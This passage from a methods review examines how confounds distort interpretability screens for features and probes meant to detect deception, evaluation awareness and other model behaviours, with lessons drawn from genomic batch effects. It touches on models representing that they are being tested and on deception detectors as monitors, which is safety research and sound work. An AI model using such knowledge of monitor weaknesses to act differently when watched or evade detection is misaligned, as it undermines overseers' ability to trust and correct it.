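This supports correcting for clustering, but some of the gap probably comes from the corrected tests being stricter. Any stricter threshold tends to keep stronger associations, which replicate more often. It would have been better to compare with the 44 strongest associations by the uncorrected test. The 74 associations also come from the same conversations, so they are not independent evidence about the correction. With only five users, the new conversations probably came from the same people as the old ones, so these replication rates may not hold for new users.

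The 30 percent rate also shows that failing the corrected test doesn't make an association false. Chance alone would produce far fewer replications.

### One pair of prompts

Many studies create their contrast with a single pair of prompts, so they have only one example of each wording, however many texts they collect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much this matters for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested.

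Researchers usually compute a direction by taking the difference between a model's mean activation on tasks with a prompt that announces a test and its mean activation on similar tasks with a prompt that describes ordinary use. They score the direction by how well it separates other texts labeled as tests from those labeled as ordinary use. The score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest. Researchers then treat this score as a property of the model and compare it across models.

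Noël wrote six test prompts and six ordinary-use prompts and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was identical in every pair, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the wording around it.

Noël compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same prompt pair but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different prompt pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the same prompt pair's direction from all tasks, so the other tasks added almost no information.

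The near-perfect agreement depends partly on how Noël built the data. In another group's published dataset, whose items vary in wording, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. About 27 percent of the variance in directions from different prompt pairs was common to all of them, while 40 percent was specific to the test prompt and 32 percent to the ordinary-use prompt. Averaging directions over several prompt pairs should therefore strengthen the shared part relative to the rest.

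Two published studies had reported opposite relationships between the score and model size. Noël reproduced both relationships in four sizes of Qwen2.5 by changing only the prompts. With one test prompt, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 when the ordinary-use prompt described an agent partway through a job, −0.02 when it described a commercial service answering an application's requests, and −0.82 when it described a private everyday chat. Across all 36 prompt pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

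When Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the scoring texts, the slopes for the 36 prompt pairs correlated at 0.776 between the halves, so each pair gave a fairly repeatable trend even with only four models. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in two other model families, although most there were positive.

**The model's share of the variance.** Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores. Much of the rest came from models responding differently to different prompts, so that one prompt pair ranked the models in one order and another pair in a different order. Noël calculated how reliably the score would distinguish models with k prompt pairs and n blocks of tasks:

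reliability = M / (M + P/k + T/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, P is the variance from models responding differently to prompts, T is the variance from models responding differently to tasks, and R is the remaining variance. With one prompt pair and one block, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, because adding tasks does not reduce P. Unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80. If the models really differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach 0.80.

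The 0.8 percent figure comes from only four models. The model's share of the variance was 3.2 percent in the Qwen3 family and 13.1 percent in OLMo-2, so the exact value doesn't generalize. In every family, though, the prompt-by-model variance was larger than the variance between models.

Noël also tested directions that should contain no information about evaluation. Noël took another study's pairs of contrasting texts and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. Across four models and two prompt layouts, these directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. One reason is that the scoring texts differ so obviously that a classifier that only counts words can separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Three of the four models scored clearly above this control under one layout, but none did under both.

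Noël concludes only that a score from one prompt pair provides little evidence about whether models represent being tested, not that they lack such a representation. One of the published scaling results largely survived the only correction Noël could apply, which lowered its correlation from 0.600 to 0.561.

Noël studied difference-of-means directions, not SAE features, but the results bear on SAE features too. In the simple encoder described earlier, each feature starts as a weighted sum, and negative sums are then set to zero. Before that step, the difference between a feature's averages on two datasets is the dot product of its encoder weights and the difference-of-means vector. If new wording turns that vector by 68 degrees, the differences for many features will change too. The top of a feature ranking could still be more stable than the vector, or less stable, because most features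 are zero on most tokens and the screen keeps only the highest scorers. A researcher can check this by running the screen separately for each prompt pair and counting how many of the top 100 features recur.

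## Incidental differences between the datasets

Writing more prompts makes a screen's estimates more precise, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the datasets. Suppose the researcher got most of the deceptive replies by asking the model to sell something and most of the honest ones with neutral instructions, so that sales talk appears in 90 percent of the deceptive replies and 10 percent of the honest ones. New prompts in the same style will keep those proportions.

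A feature's mean difference is the sum of two parts:

mean difference = target effect + (nuisance effect × imbalance)

The target effect is how much the feature's average would change if replies became deceptive and nothing else changed. The nuisance effect is how much it would change if otherwise similar replies gained sales talk. The imbalance is the difference in how common sales talk is between the datasets, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Every other nuisance adds its own effect multiplied by its own imbalance.

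Suppose a feature responds to sales talk but not to deception, with a target effect of 0 and a nuisance effect of 2. Its mean difference is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If its standard deviation is 4, d is 0.4, which is easily significant after Bonferroni correction with 2,000 independent replies per dataset. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.35 to 1.85. With 50,000 replies per dataset, it narrows to between 1.55 and 1.65. The extra replies make the estimate of the total difference more precise, but they don't show how much of it comes from each effect.

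Text datasets can differ in many ways besides the target behavior:

| Nuisance | How it can differ | What may rank high as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Refusals are shorter than answers | Almost any feature, if the score is a maximum |
| Topic | The lies are about cars, the honest replies about history | Features for cars |
| Vocabulary | Reasoning traces contain "wait" and "therefore" | Features for those words |
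| System prompt | Only one side has instructions to keep a secret | Features for secrecy or role-play |
| Which model wrote the text | One model wrote the lies, another the honest replies | Features for stock phrases and formatting |
| Whether the tested model wrote the text | The model wrote the honest replies, and a person wrote the lies | Features for the model's usual style |
| How likely the tested model finds the text | The lies contain wording the model would rarely choose | Features for errors or surprising words |

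The last two are easy to miss because the researcher can't see them by reading the texts. They depend on the model under study, so a dataset balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another.

### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

Ma and colleagues' screen for reasoning features had most of these problems. They cut all texts to the same length but compared model-written reasoning traces with general web text, which differed in topic, vocabulary and author. They also ran the screen with two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 features were in the top 100 for both datasets, depending on the model and layer.

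To see what the features responded to, they ran a token injection test on the top features in 22 configurations. Twenty of these covered different combinations of model, layer and dataset, with features ranked by Cohen's d. The other two repeated one of the 20, ranking features by AUROC in one case and by the ratio of firing rates in the other. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in reasoning traces and inserted some of them, typically three, into 64-token passages of web text. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one that raised the feature's activation most.

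In the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90 percent of the features responded, where a response is any rise with a d of at least 0.2. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the range for the other eight is 43 to 96 percent. The share of features with a large effect (a d of at least 0.8) was 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations and 1 to 8 percent in the older Gemma 2 models.

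The small effects are probably not due to chance. With 500 passages per condition, an unaffected feature would reach an effect of 0.2 in any of the eight attempts less than 1 percent of the time. But these effects may explain only a small part of a feature's activity on reasoning text. In one configuration, the average activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning text. The comparison passages were unmodified. Inserting three unrelated tokens into them would have shown how much of the rise came from disrupting the text.

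Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 of the unresponsive features in each configuration. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on phrases that merely accompany it, and stay active when the reasoning was rephrased. Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexamples: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning traces that should leave it inactive. None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the others met the criteria.

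One feature in Gemma-3-4B, for example, activated on "First, I need to" in reasoning traces. It also activated when the phrase was used to describe coring an apple, but it barely activated on a paraphrased reasoning trace that began with different words.

**Why sparsity can favor a cue.** Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this pattern. In their simplified model, the activations on a reasoning text are

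h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue that appears in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The rest of the reasoning, b·g, varies from text to text and spreads randomly over many other directions. An idealized autoencoder has all the right directions, but each unit of activation adds λ to its loss. The code that minimizes this loss moves each coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate with magnitude below λ/2 to zero.

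Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ/2 is 0.25. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.75. If the rest of the reasoning spreads over four directions, its typical coordinate is about 0.5, and the code keeps 42 percent of the total squared size of that part. If it spreads over 100 directions, the typical coordinate is about 0.1, nearly all of the coordinates become zero, and the code keeps about 0.2 percent. Ma and colleagues prove that an upper bound on this share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

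The theorem applies to any stable direction, whether or not it represents a word. In its model, everything about reasoning except the cue varies randomly around zero. If reasoning also had a stable direction, the same code would preserve it as well as it preserves the cue. So the theorem shows how a sparse code could lose a spread-out behavior, but not that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

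The criteria may have been too strict, because almost any imperfect feature could fail them. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind per feature, and the search stopped once the feature had responded incorrectly to three of each. A feature that responded correctly to 90 percent of such texts would still make three errors of each kind about 79 percent of the time.

But most searches were much shorter. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and three-quarters finished within two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A feature that was right 90 percent of the time would have only about a one in 200 chance of failing that quickly. The test for a miss was also strict, since the feature's activation had to stay below a twentieth of its highest activation on reasoning. So these features did respond wrongly to many of Gemini's texts, although Gemini wrote those texts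 to produce wrong responses.

Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the narrator has to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return and works out how to open the grate, so a planning feature should be active on it.

The study also lacks a positive control, a feature that the test should accept. Running the same search on features for French text or a particular city would show how often the test rejects features most people would consider genuine.

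*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) offers a partial substitute, an easier version of the paraphrase test in which the writer isn't trying to avoid the feature. Tian and colleagues had a language model write ten new texts similar to each feature's activating examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in Gemma 2 2B, only 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. Most ordinary features therefore pass this easier test, but they had already excluded about four-fifths of their sample because those features were rare or often inactive on shortened examples.

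They also checked their generated texts against controls. Raters who didn't know each text's source judged 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. The raters always gave texts written for other features one of the two lowest ratings. Ma and colleagues had no such check, and they used Gemini both to write the counterexamples and to make the final judgment.

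The study is good evidence that this kind of contrast mostly selects features for phrases. A better-matched contrast might have produced different candidates, so the study is weak evidence about whether any reasoning feature exists.

### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

A researcher might hope to detect nuisances from accuracy, on the theory that a feature or probe that partly tracks the wrong thing will make more mistakes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument against this. Let T be 1 for texts with the target property and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 or 0 for a nuisance. Compare two scores:

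s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, texts with the target property score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every positive text above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes with the nuisance. If the nuisance is more common among the positive texts, ranking by mean difference will even place s₂ above the other score.

Klein measured how often this happens, using probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. The two agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews. Klein trained 70 probes per setting, varying the layer and the fitting method, and compared those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

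To measure nuisance sensitivity, Klein used edits that changed only the nuisance, such as rewriting the comments on the food. The sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score, divided by the average gap in score between positive and negative texts. At 0, the edits have no net effect. At 1, changing the food comments moves the "service" score as much as changing the service comments should. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

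| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC | Equally accurate probes | Nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the service | Praise for the food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative review | First-person wording | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models.

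Klein then retrained the probes on data where target and nuisance were independent. In the last three settings, the sensitivity of the best probes fell to between −0.08 and 0.08. For food and service on Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28. Some of the remaining sensitivity may come from overlap in the model's activations, since the directions for praising food and praising service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83.

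In Amazon reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive reviews, while negation is much more common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made both equally correlated with the target in training, the probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. This helps explain where the sensitivity comes from, since the correlation in the training data mattered more than any natural association with sentiment.

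Klein did not test SAE features. A probe can combine thousands of activations to exploit a nuisance variable, whereas SAE training fixes each feature before the screen begins. Balancing the data can therefore only keep the screen from ranking features higher because they respond to the nuisance variable; it can't make the features themselves respond to it less.

### Matched pairs

A matched design pairs each deceptive reply with an honest one that shares as much as possible with it, such as the question, the system prompt, the length and the model that wrote it. Subtracting within each pair then cancels these shared influences.

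Exact matches for individual texts aren't always available. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied whether models represent being tested, starting with benchmark questions that had a median length of 248 characters and user prompts with a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and sampled the same number of user prompts from each bin. This matches the length distributions without pairing individual texts, and the method works for any nuisance variable the researcher can measure.

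Creating the second text in a pair by rewriting the first gives closer matches but can introduce new differences. When Devbunova had a language model turn user prompts into multiple-choice questions, some rewrites came with answers already filled in. A probe labeled 55 to 70 percent of the rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterward. If possible, the same model should rewrite both texts in each pair.

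Some differences are part of the behavior and shouldn't be removed by matching. Refusals, for example, are usually short because the model has declined to answer. If the researcher keeps only refusals as long as full answers, the screen will find features of unusually wordy refusals. A researcher can use a feature that partly tracks length to monitor ordinary refusals, but not to explain how the model represents refusing.

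### Crossed two-by-two designs

A crossed design collects texts for every combination of target and nuisance. For the sales example, the researcher would collect 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest replies under sales instructions, and the same numbers under neutral instructions. Let SD, SH, ND and NH be a feature's averages in these four cells, where S and N stand for sales and neutral, and D and H for deceptive and honest. Then

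- target effect = [(SD − SH) + (ND − NH)] / 2
- nuisance effect = [(SD − ND) + (SH − NH)] / 2
- interaction = (SD − SH) − (ND − NH)

The interaction is how much the effect of deception changes between the two kinds of instructions. The table applies the formulas to three invented features. The "original difference" is the difference the unbalanced datasets would give, where 90 percent of the deceptive replies and 10 percent of the honest ones contain sales talk.

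| Feature responds to | SD | SH | ND | NH | Original difference | Target effect | Nuisance effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales talk | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive selling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The original screen ranks the deception feature last. In the crossed design, the sales feature's score drops to zero and the other two features tie. The interaction separates them, since the deceptive-selling feature responds to lies only under sales instructions. A researcher looking for deception in general could require a positive difference under both kinds of instructions, and only the deception feature would pass.

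Crossing does not reduce precision when the cells are equal in size and the replies are independent. Four cells of 1,000 replies give as precise an estimate of the target effect as an ordinary comparison of 2,000 replies with 2,000. The unbalanced datasets also contain all four combinations, but two of the cells have only 200 replies, so a crossed analysis of them is only as precise as a balanced one with 720 replies per side. Each cell also needs several independent prompts, for the reasons given in the previous section.

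Devbunova compared all four combinations of context (a test or ordinary use) and format (a benchmark layout or casual text). A probe trained on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual user prompts, labeled as tests 94.5 percent of ordinary prompts in a benchmark layout and none of the casual texts from a test dataset. A probe trained on all four combinations mislabeled only 7.2 percent of the ordinary prompts in a benchmark layout and correctly identified every casual text from the test dataset.

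The first result is strong evidence that the usual probe detects layout. The second is weaker evidence that the new probe detects tests, because most of the cells came from different datasets and the probe was trained on examples from all of them. The casual test items were opening lines of dialogues, which need not contain any sign of a test, so the probe may only have learned to recognize that dataset. Ruling this out would require several sources for each cell, with some held back for testing.

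The confound in a crossed design can also be a property of the model rather than the text. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, crossed whether an answer was correct with whether the model itself later judged it correct. These usually agree, so a direction built from correct and incorrect answers could reflect either. Lu built such directions from mathematics or film questions and tested them on the other subject, using only answers where correctness and the model's judgment disagreed. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87). A "correctness" direction may therefore partly track the model's judgment of its answer. The study used confident judgments on questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes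 incorrectly, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

Sometimes the data contain no examples of the behavior without the confound. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, some of them about events after its training data ended. All 147 refusals were on those later questions, so the data can't separate refusing from being asked about later events. Kazei therefore compared refusals only with wrong answers to later questions. This removes the confound, but the result applies only to such questions.

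### Nuisance contrasts and placebo edits

If a researcher can't fill all four cells, they can often still run a second screen on the nuisance alone. Comparing honest sales replies with honest neutral ones, for example, shows which features respond to sales talk. Any feature near the top of both this list and the deception list is a doubtful candidate, but it may also respond to deception, so it needs a closer test rather than automatic removal.

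Such a contrast can also rule out a suspected confound. Devbunova rewrote casual user prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, and the standard probe still labeled almost none of them as tests. So the probe's errors came from the layout, not the formal style.

Edits make this test more precise, because each text serves as its own comparison. Klein's procedure could be adapted to check the top 100 features of a screen:

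1. Edit each text to change only the nuisance, for example by removing the sales talk from a deceptive reply.
2. Measure the average change in each feature.
3. Divide the change by the feature's original mean difference.
4. Repeat with placebo edits, which change neither target nor nuisance.

Klein's placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. They usually moved the probe scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes, so editing alone does not explain the much larger shifts from food or gender edits. A good placebo should change about as many words as the real edit. Klein's changed fewer words than the rewrites of the restaurant reviews, which makes that comparison somewhat too favorable to the claim that the probes respond to nuisance features.

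The edits need checking too. Klein used only those that two language models both accepted, which was 93 percent of the gender edits but 41 percent of the food edits. To test the models, Klein planted errors in edits they had accepted. The two models both accepted at most 8 percent of reversed opinions, but 52 to 88 percent of small factual changes. Negation was especially hard to edit cleanly because replacing "not good" with "bad" also makes the opinion stronger.

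### Surface-form baselines

A surface-form baseline is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model's activations. A common one uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that appear in few of the texts. If this classifier separates the two datasets almost perfectly, a feature can get a high score by responding to a few words.

TF-IDF's results vary a lot between behaviors. For sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of an activation probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). It reached only 0.83 for sentiment, where word counts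 miss that "not bad" is positive, while a method using activations reached 0.97.

Kazei used a stricter baseline, requiring each probe on the activations to beat the best of four classifiers. These used the question's words, its length and similar measurements, its subject area, and how hard Kazei expected it to be. When predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probes beat the baseline by at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the noise. When predicting whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer, they beat it by 7.4 points, and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Without the baseline, both kinds of prediction would have looked successful.

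A probe that only matches the TF-IDF baseline may still detect the behavior, because a refusal consists partly of recognizable words. But a tie means these datasets can't distinguish a feature for refusing from a feature for the words "I can't". A probe that beats the baseline may still rely on an incidental difference that TF-IDF doesn't capture, such as word order or the probability the tested model assigns to the text.

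A baseline is most informative on texts from a new source, where the incidental vocabulary has changed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than an activation probe on other datasets. The equivalent test for a contrast screen is to run both the top features and the word classifier on the new texts and compare how much accuracy each loses.

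## Batch effects in genomics and the limits of correction

Researchers often notice a confound only after collecting their data, and then try to remove it statistically instead of collecting the data again. Biologists have about two decades of experience with such corrections for batch effects. The corrections work well when every batch contains both groups in similar proportions. They can't help when each group has its own batches, and when batches mix the groups in uneven proportions, they can make results look far more certain than they are.

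### Three cases

In *Common genetic variants account for differences in gene expression among ethnic groups* (2007), Spielman and colleagues compared the activity of 4,197 genes in cells from people of European and Asian ancestry. About 26 percent of the genes differed in activity between the two groups after correction for the number of tests.

Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalyzed the data and estimated the total share of genes that differ, including those whose differences are too weak to reach significance individually. If a gene doesn't differ, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the number of large p-values indicates how many such genes there are. For example, if 11 percent of the p-values are above 0.5, about 22 percent of the genes probably don't differ.

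By this method, 78 percent of the genes differed. Akey and colleagues found this implausible because their own comparison of people of European and African ancestry had given about 17 percent. The larger sample explained only part of the gap, since random subsets of eight people per group, the size of their own study, still gave an average of 43 percent.

They then looked up the processing dates in the raw data files. The laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004 and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006.

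| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Processing years | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, adjusted for year | 0% |
| Processing years, European samples only | 79% |

The last row is the best evidence of a batch effect, because ancestry is the same throughout. Year and ancestry coincided almost completely, so adjusting for one also removed the effect of the other, and the 0 percent is therefore not evidence that the populations are alike. Akey and colleagues concluded only that nobody could use these data to attribute the differences to biology.

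In a reply, Spielman and Cheung accepted that batch and population coincided, and that the randomization their paper described "was not actually done". They defended their findings with other evidence, including a study by another group. This was sensible, because reanalyzing the original data can't separate population differences from batch effects, but data collected in different batches can.

The second case comes from the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome. The consortium reported that gene activity depends more on species than on tissue. As Madhusoodanan explains in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*, a mouse heart would then resemble a mouse liver more than a human heart in gene activity. If true, this would have cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease.

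*A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data* (Gilad and Mizrahi-Man, 2015) used identifiers in the data files to work out which machine, run and lane had sequenced each of the 26 samples. The samples fell into five batches, only one of which contained both human and mouse samples. They grouped mostly by species before batch correction, as the consortium had reported, but mostly by tissue afterward.

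The corrected result is weaker than it looks, because removing the batch differences also removed most of the species differences. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge this, and they call the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong". Earlier studies provide better evidence for grouping by tissue.

In the third case, the data processing created the difference. A paper in *Nature* in March 2020 reported that traces of microbial DNA could distinguish 33 types of cancer with near-perfect accuracy. Some of the microbes were odd. Adrenal tumors appeared to contain a virus known only from shrimp, and bladder cancer seemed to attract bacteria that grow on seaweed (The New York Times, 2023).

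*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) identified two basic errors in a Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer. Most of the sequences counted as bacterial were human, and the transformation of the raw counts gave each tumor type distinctive values, even for microbes with no detected DNA. The classifiers could then recognize a cancer by these artificial values. The article had 610 citations when the journal retracted it in June 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

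Processing can give zero counts values that identify a sample's class, as an invented example shows. A common transformation adds half a read to each count, converts the result to reads per million and takes the base-2 logarithm. A microbe with no reads then gets a value of about −1 in a sample with 1 million reads and −4.3 in one with 10 million. If a laboratory sequences one tumor type more deeply, every absent microbe will separate that type from the others. Testing a classifier on held-out samples won't reveal the problem if those samples went through the same processing.

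In a contrast screen, adding a small constant to every activation and then dividing by the length of the reply would create a false difference between datasets whose replies differ in length. Researchers can easily check for this kind of error by running an artificial feature that is zero on every text through the whole pipeline. If its values differ between the datasets at the end, the processing created the difference.

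**How common batch effects are.** In nine public datasets from a range of genomic technologies, between 32 and 99.5 percent of the measurements varied significantly with processing date or group. Three of the datasets were already known to have batch problems, but four of the other six had higher percentages than any of those three. One of the known cases was a study of blood proteins that led to a test for ovarian cancer. In that study, cancer status coincided with processing day, and the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test until it was validated further.

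Careful laboratory work doesn't prevent batch effects. In *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016) kept the laboratory, operator and reagents the same, but these effects still accounted for as much as 40 percent of the variance in their data.

### When batch and group coincide

Suppose that every deceptive reply comes from batch 1 and every honest reply from batch 2. A batch here could be a prompt template, a source dataset, the model that wrote the replies, or a run with particular sampling settings. As Oytam and colleagues write it, the difference between the two averages is then

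(T₁ − T₂) + (B₁ − B₂)

T is the effect of the group and B the effect of the batch. If a feature's averages differ by 5, T could be 5 and B 0, or the reverse, or they could be 7 and −2. Adding any number to T and subtracting it from B leaves the prediction for every reply unchanged, so no statistical method can separate the two effects, however many replies there are. Separating them requires new data or an assumption from outside the data.

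The same problem occurs with neural network activations. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, trained linear probes to recognize tumors from the activations of networks that process tissue images. In one training set, all 3,200 normal images came from one Dutch hospital and all 3,200 tumor images from another. The test set swapped the hospitals. For the standard networks, the AUROC fell to nearly zero, much worse than guessing, because the probes had learned to recognize the hospital. When both hospitals were equally represented in each class, probes on the same networks did well.

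The paper's own method had a language model describe only the biological content of each image, then converted the descriptions into numbers. It stayed near-perfect on the reversed test. This is consistent with the algebra, because the instruction to ignore stain color and brightness supplied the outside assumption. On a second dataset, from three institutions, the method also got worse as confounding increased, but it was the only one to stay above 0.5 when confounding was complete.

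### How the corrections work

The simplest correction is a regression with a batch term. It has the same form as the mixed model described earlier, but with a shift for each batch instead of each prompt. It estimates the effect of deception by comparing deceptive and honest replies within each batch, so a batch with only one kind of reply contributes nothing to the comparison.

**ComBat.** This popular method allows each batch to change both the average and the spread of a gene's values. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, describe how it pools information across genes. Batches are often small, so the estimated shift for a single gene is noisy, and ComBat pulls it toward the average shift of all genes in that batch. On a standardized scale, the usual formula is

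shrunken shift = (nτ²g + δ²a) / (nτ² + δ²)

Here g is the gene's own estimated shift, a is the average shift across genes, n is the number of samples in the batch, τ² is the variance of the shifts between genes, and δ² is the gene's variance within the batch. If g is 0.8, a is 0.2, τ² is 0.1 and δ² is 1, the shrunken shift is 0.5 with 10 samples and 0.79 with 1,000. A contrast screen usually has hundreds of replies per batch, so shrinkage would change the estimates little.

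Where shrinkage matters, it can create differences between batches. A gene with no real shift would get an estimated shift of 0.1 in the batch of 10 after shrinkage, and subtracting this would lower all its values there. ComBat also assumes that the remaining variation follows a bell curve, which poorly describes SAE features that are zero on most texts.

Adding a batch also changes the corrected values of earlier batches, so a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold on a corrected feature would become unreliable. The 2018 paper's solution is to keep one batch fixed as a reference and adjust all later batches to match it.

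The true causes of a batch effect often go unrecorded. In one of the nine public datasets, 32 percent of the measurements varied with the processing date, but up to 73 percent varied with a single pattern that the analysts extracted from the data. *Capturing heterogeneity in gene expression* (Leek and Storey, 2007) introduced surrogate variable analysis, which estimates such patterns directly. In outline, the method subtracts the target's estimated effect from every gene's measurements, identifies patterns that many genes share in the remainder, and adds these patterns to the regression as if they were known batches.

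In a contrast screen, this method could find nuisances the researcher never thought of, such as an unusual topic in some of the replies. But it can't find a nuisance that coincides exactly with deception, because the first step removes it. It might also find a pattern that is part of the behavior, such as how blatant the lie is, and adjusting for that would remove some of what the researcher wants to study.

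The remove unwanted variation (RUV) method uses negative controls, which are genes that the target shouldn't affect. Any pattern these genes share must come from something else, so the researcher uses them to estimate the unwanted variation and then adjusts all the other genes for it.

The equivalent controls for a language model would be features that deception shouldn't affect, perhaps those for line breaks, punctuation or word fragments. But a model that is lying might write longer sentences and use more commas, so a researcher should first check on a balanced dataset that the controls don't respond to deception. The controls also have to respond to the nuisance. If the nuisance is sales talk in English, for example, a feature for French text can't be used to measure it.

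Negative controls don't solve complete confounding either. If the target behavior doesn't affect a punctuation feature, the entire difference in that feature between the datasets is a batch effect, but the batch may affect a secrecy feature by a different amount. Estimating that amount requires replies of the same kind from both batches.

**Removing a nuisance direction.** With activations, a researcher can also correct the data before the SAE encodes them. They compute the difference between the average activations on honest sales replies and honest neutral replies, scale it to length 1, and call it v. They then replace each activation vector x with

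x′ = x − (x · v)v

This removes everything along v, including any part of the target direction. For example, Klein's directions for praising food and praising service overlap so much that removing one would leave only 56 to 76 percent of the length of the other. The SAE was also never trained on edited activations, so its features may respond to them unexpectedly. It seems safer to leave the activations alone and adjust the feature values in a regression.

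Newer corrections still depend on balanced data. In *Revisiting batch effect correction*, Harrar and Shaham (2026) train a neural network to encode the data so that a second network can't identify the batch from the code. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the code retains all the biological information. But the proof assumes biology and batch are independent, so it doesn't cover confounded designs like those of the population and mouse studies.

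### False confidence after correction

Researchers often correct the data for batch effects and then analyze them as if no correction had been made. This can go wrong in two opposite ways when the groups are unevenly spread across the batches.

Subtracting each batch's average without regard to the groups also removes some of the real group difference. To avoid this, many correction methods estimate the batch shifts and the group difference together, then subtract only the batch shifts. This gives the same estimate of the group difference as a regression with a batch term. But an ordinary t-test on the corrected data treats the batch shifts as known exactly, when they are estimates that may rest on only a few samples.

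Batch correction can cause two errors, and the size of each depends on r, the correlation between group and batch. Subtracting batch averages multiplies the real difference between groups by 1 − r². Testing the corrected data as if they were raw inflates t by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²).

The table applies this to the running example, with 2,000 independent replies per side, a Bonferroni correction and 65,486 unlinked features. The first column gives the shares of deceptive and honest replies that contain sales talk, and the second gives the size of an equally informative balanced dataset.

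| Sales talk in deceptive / honest replies | Equivalent balanced replies per side | Real difference left after subtracting batch averages | Unlinked features that pass after "correct, then test" |
|---|---|---|---|
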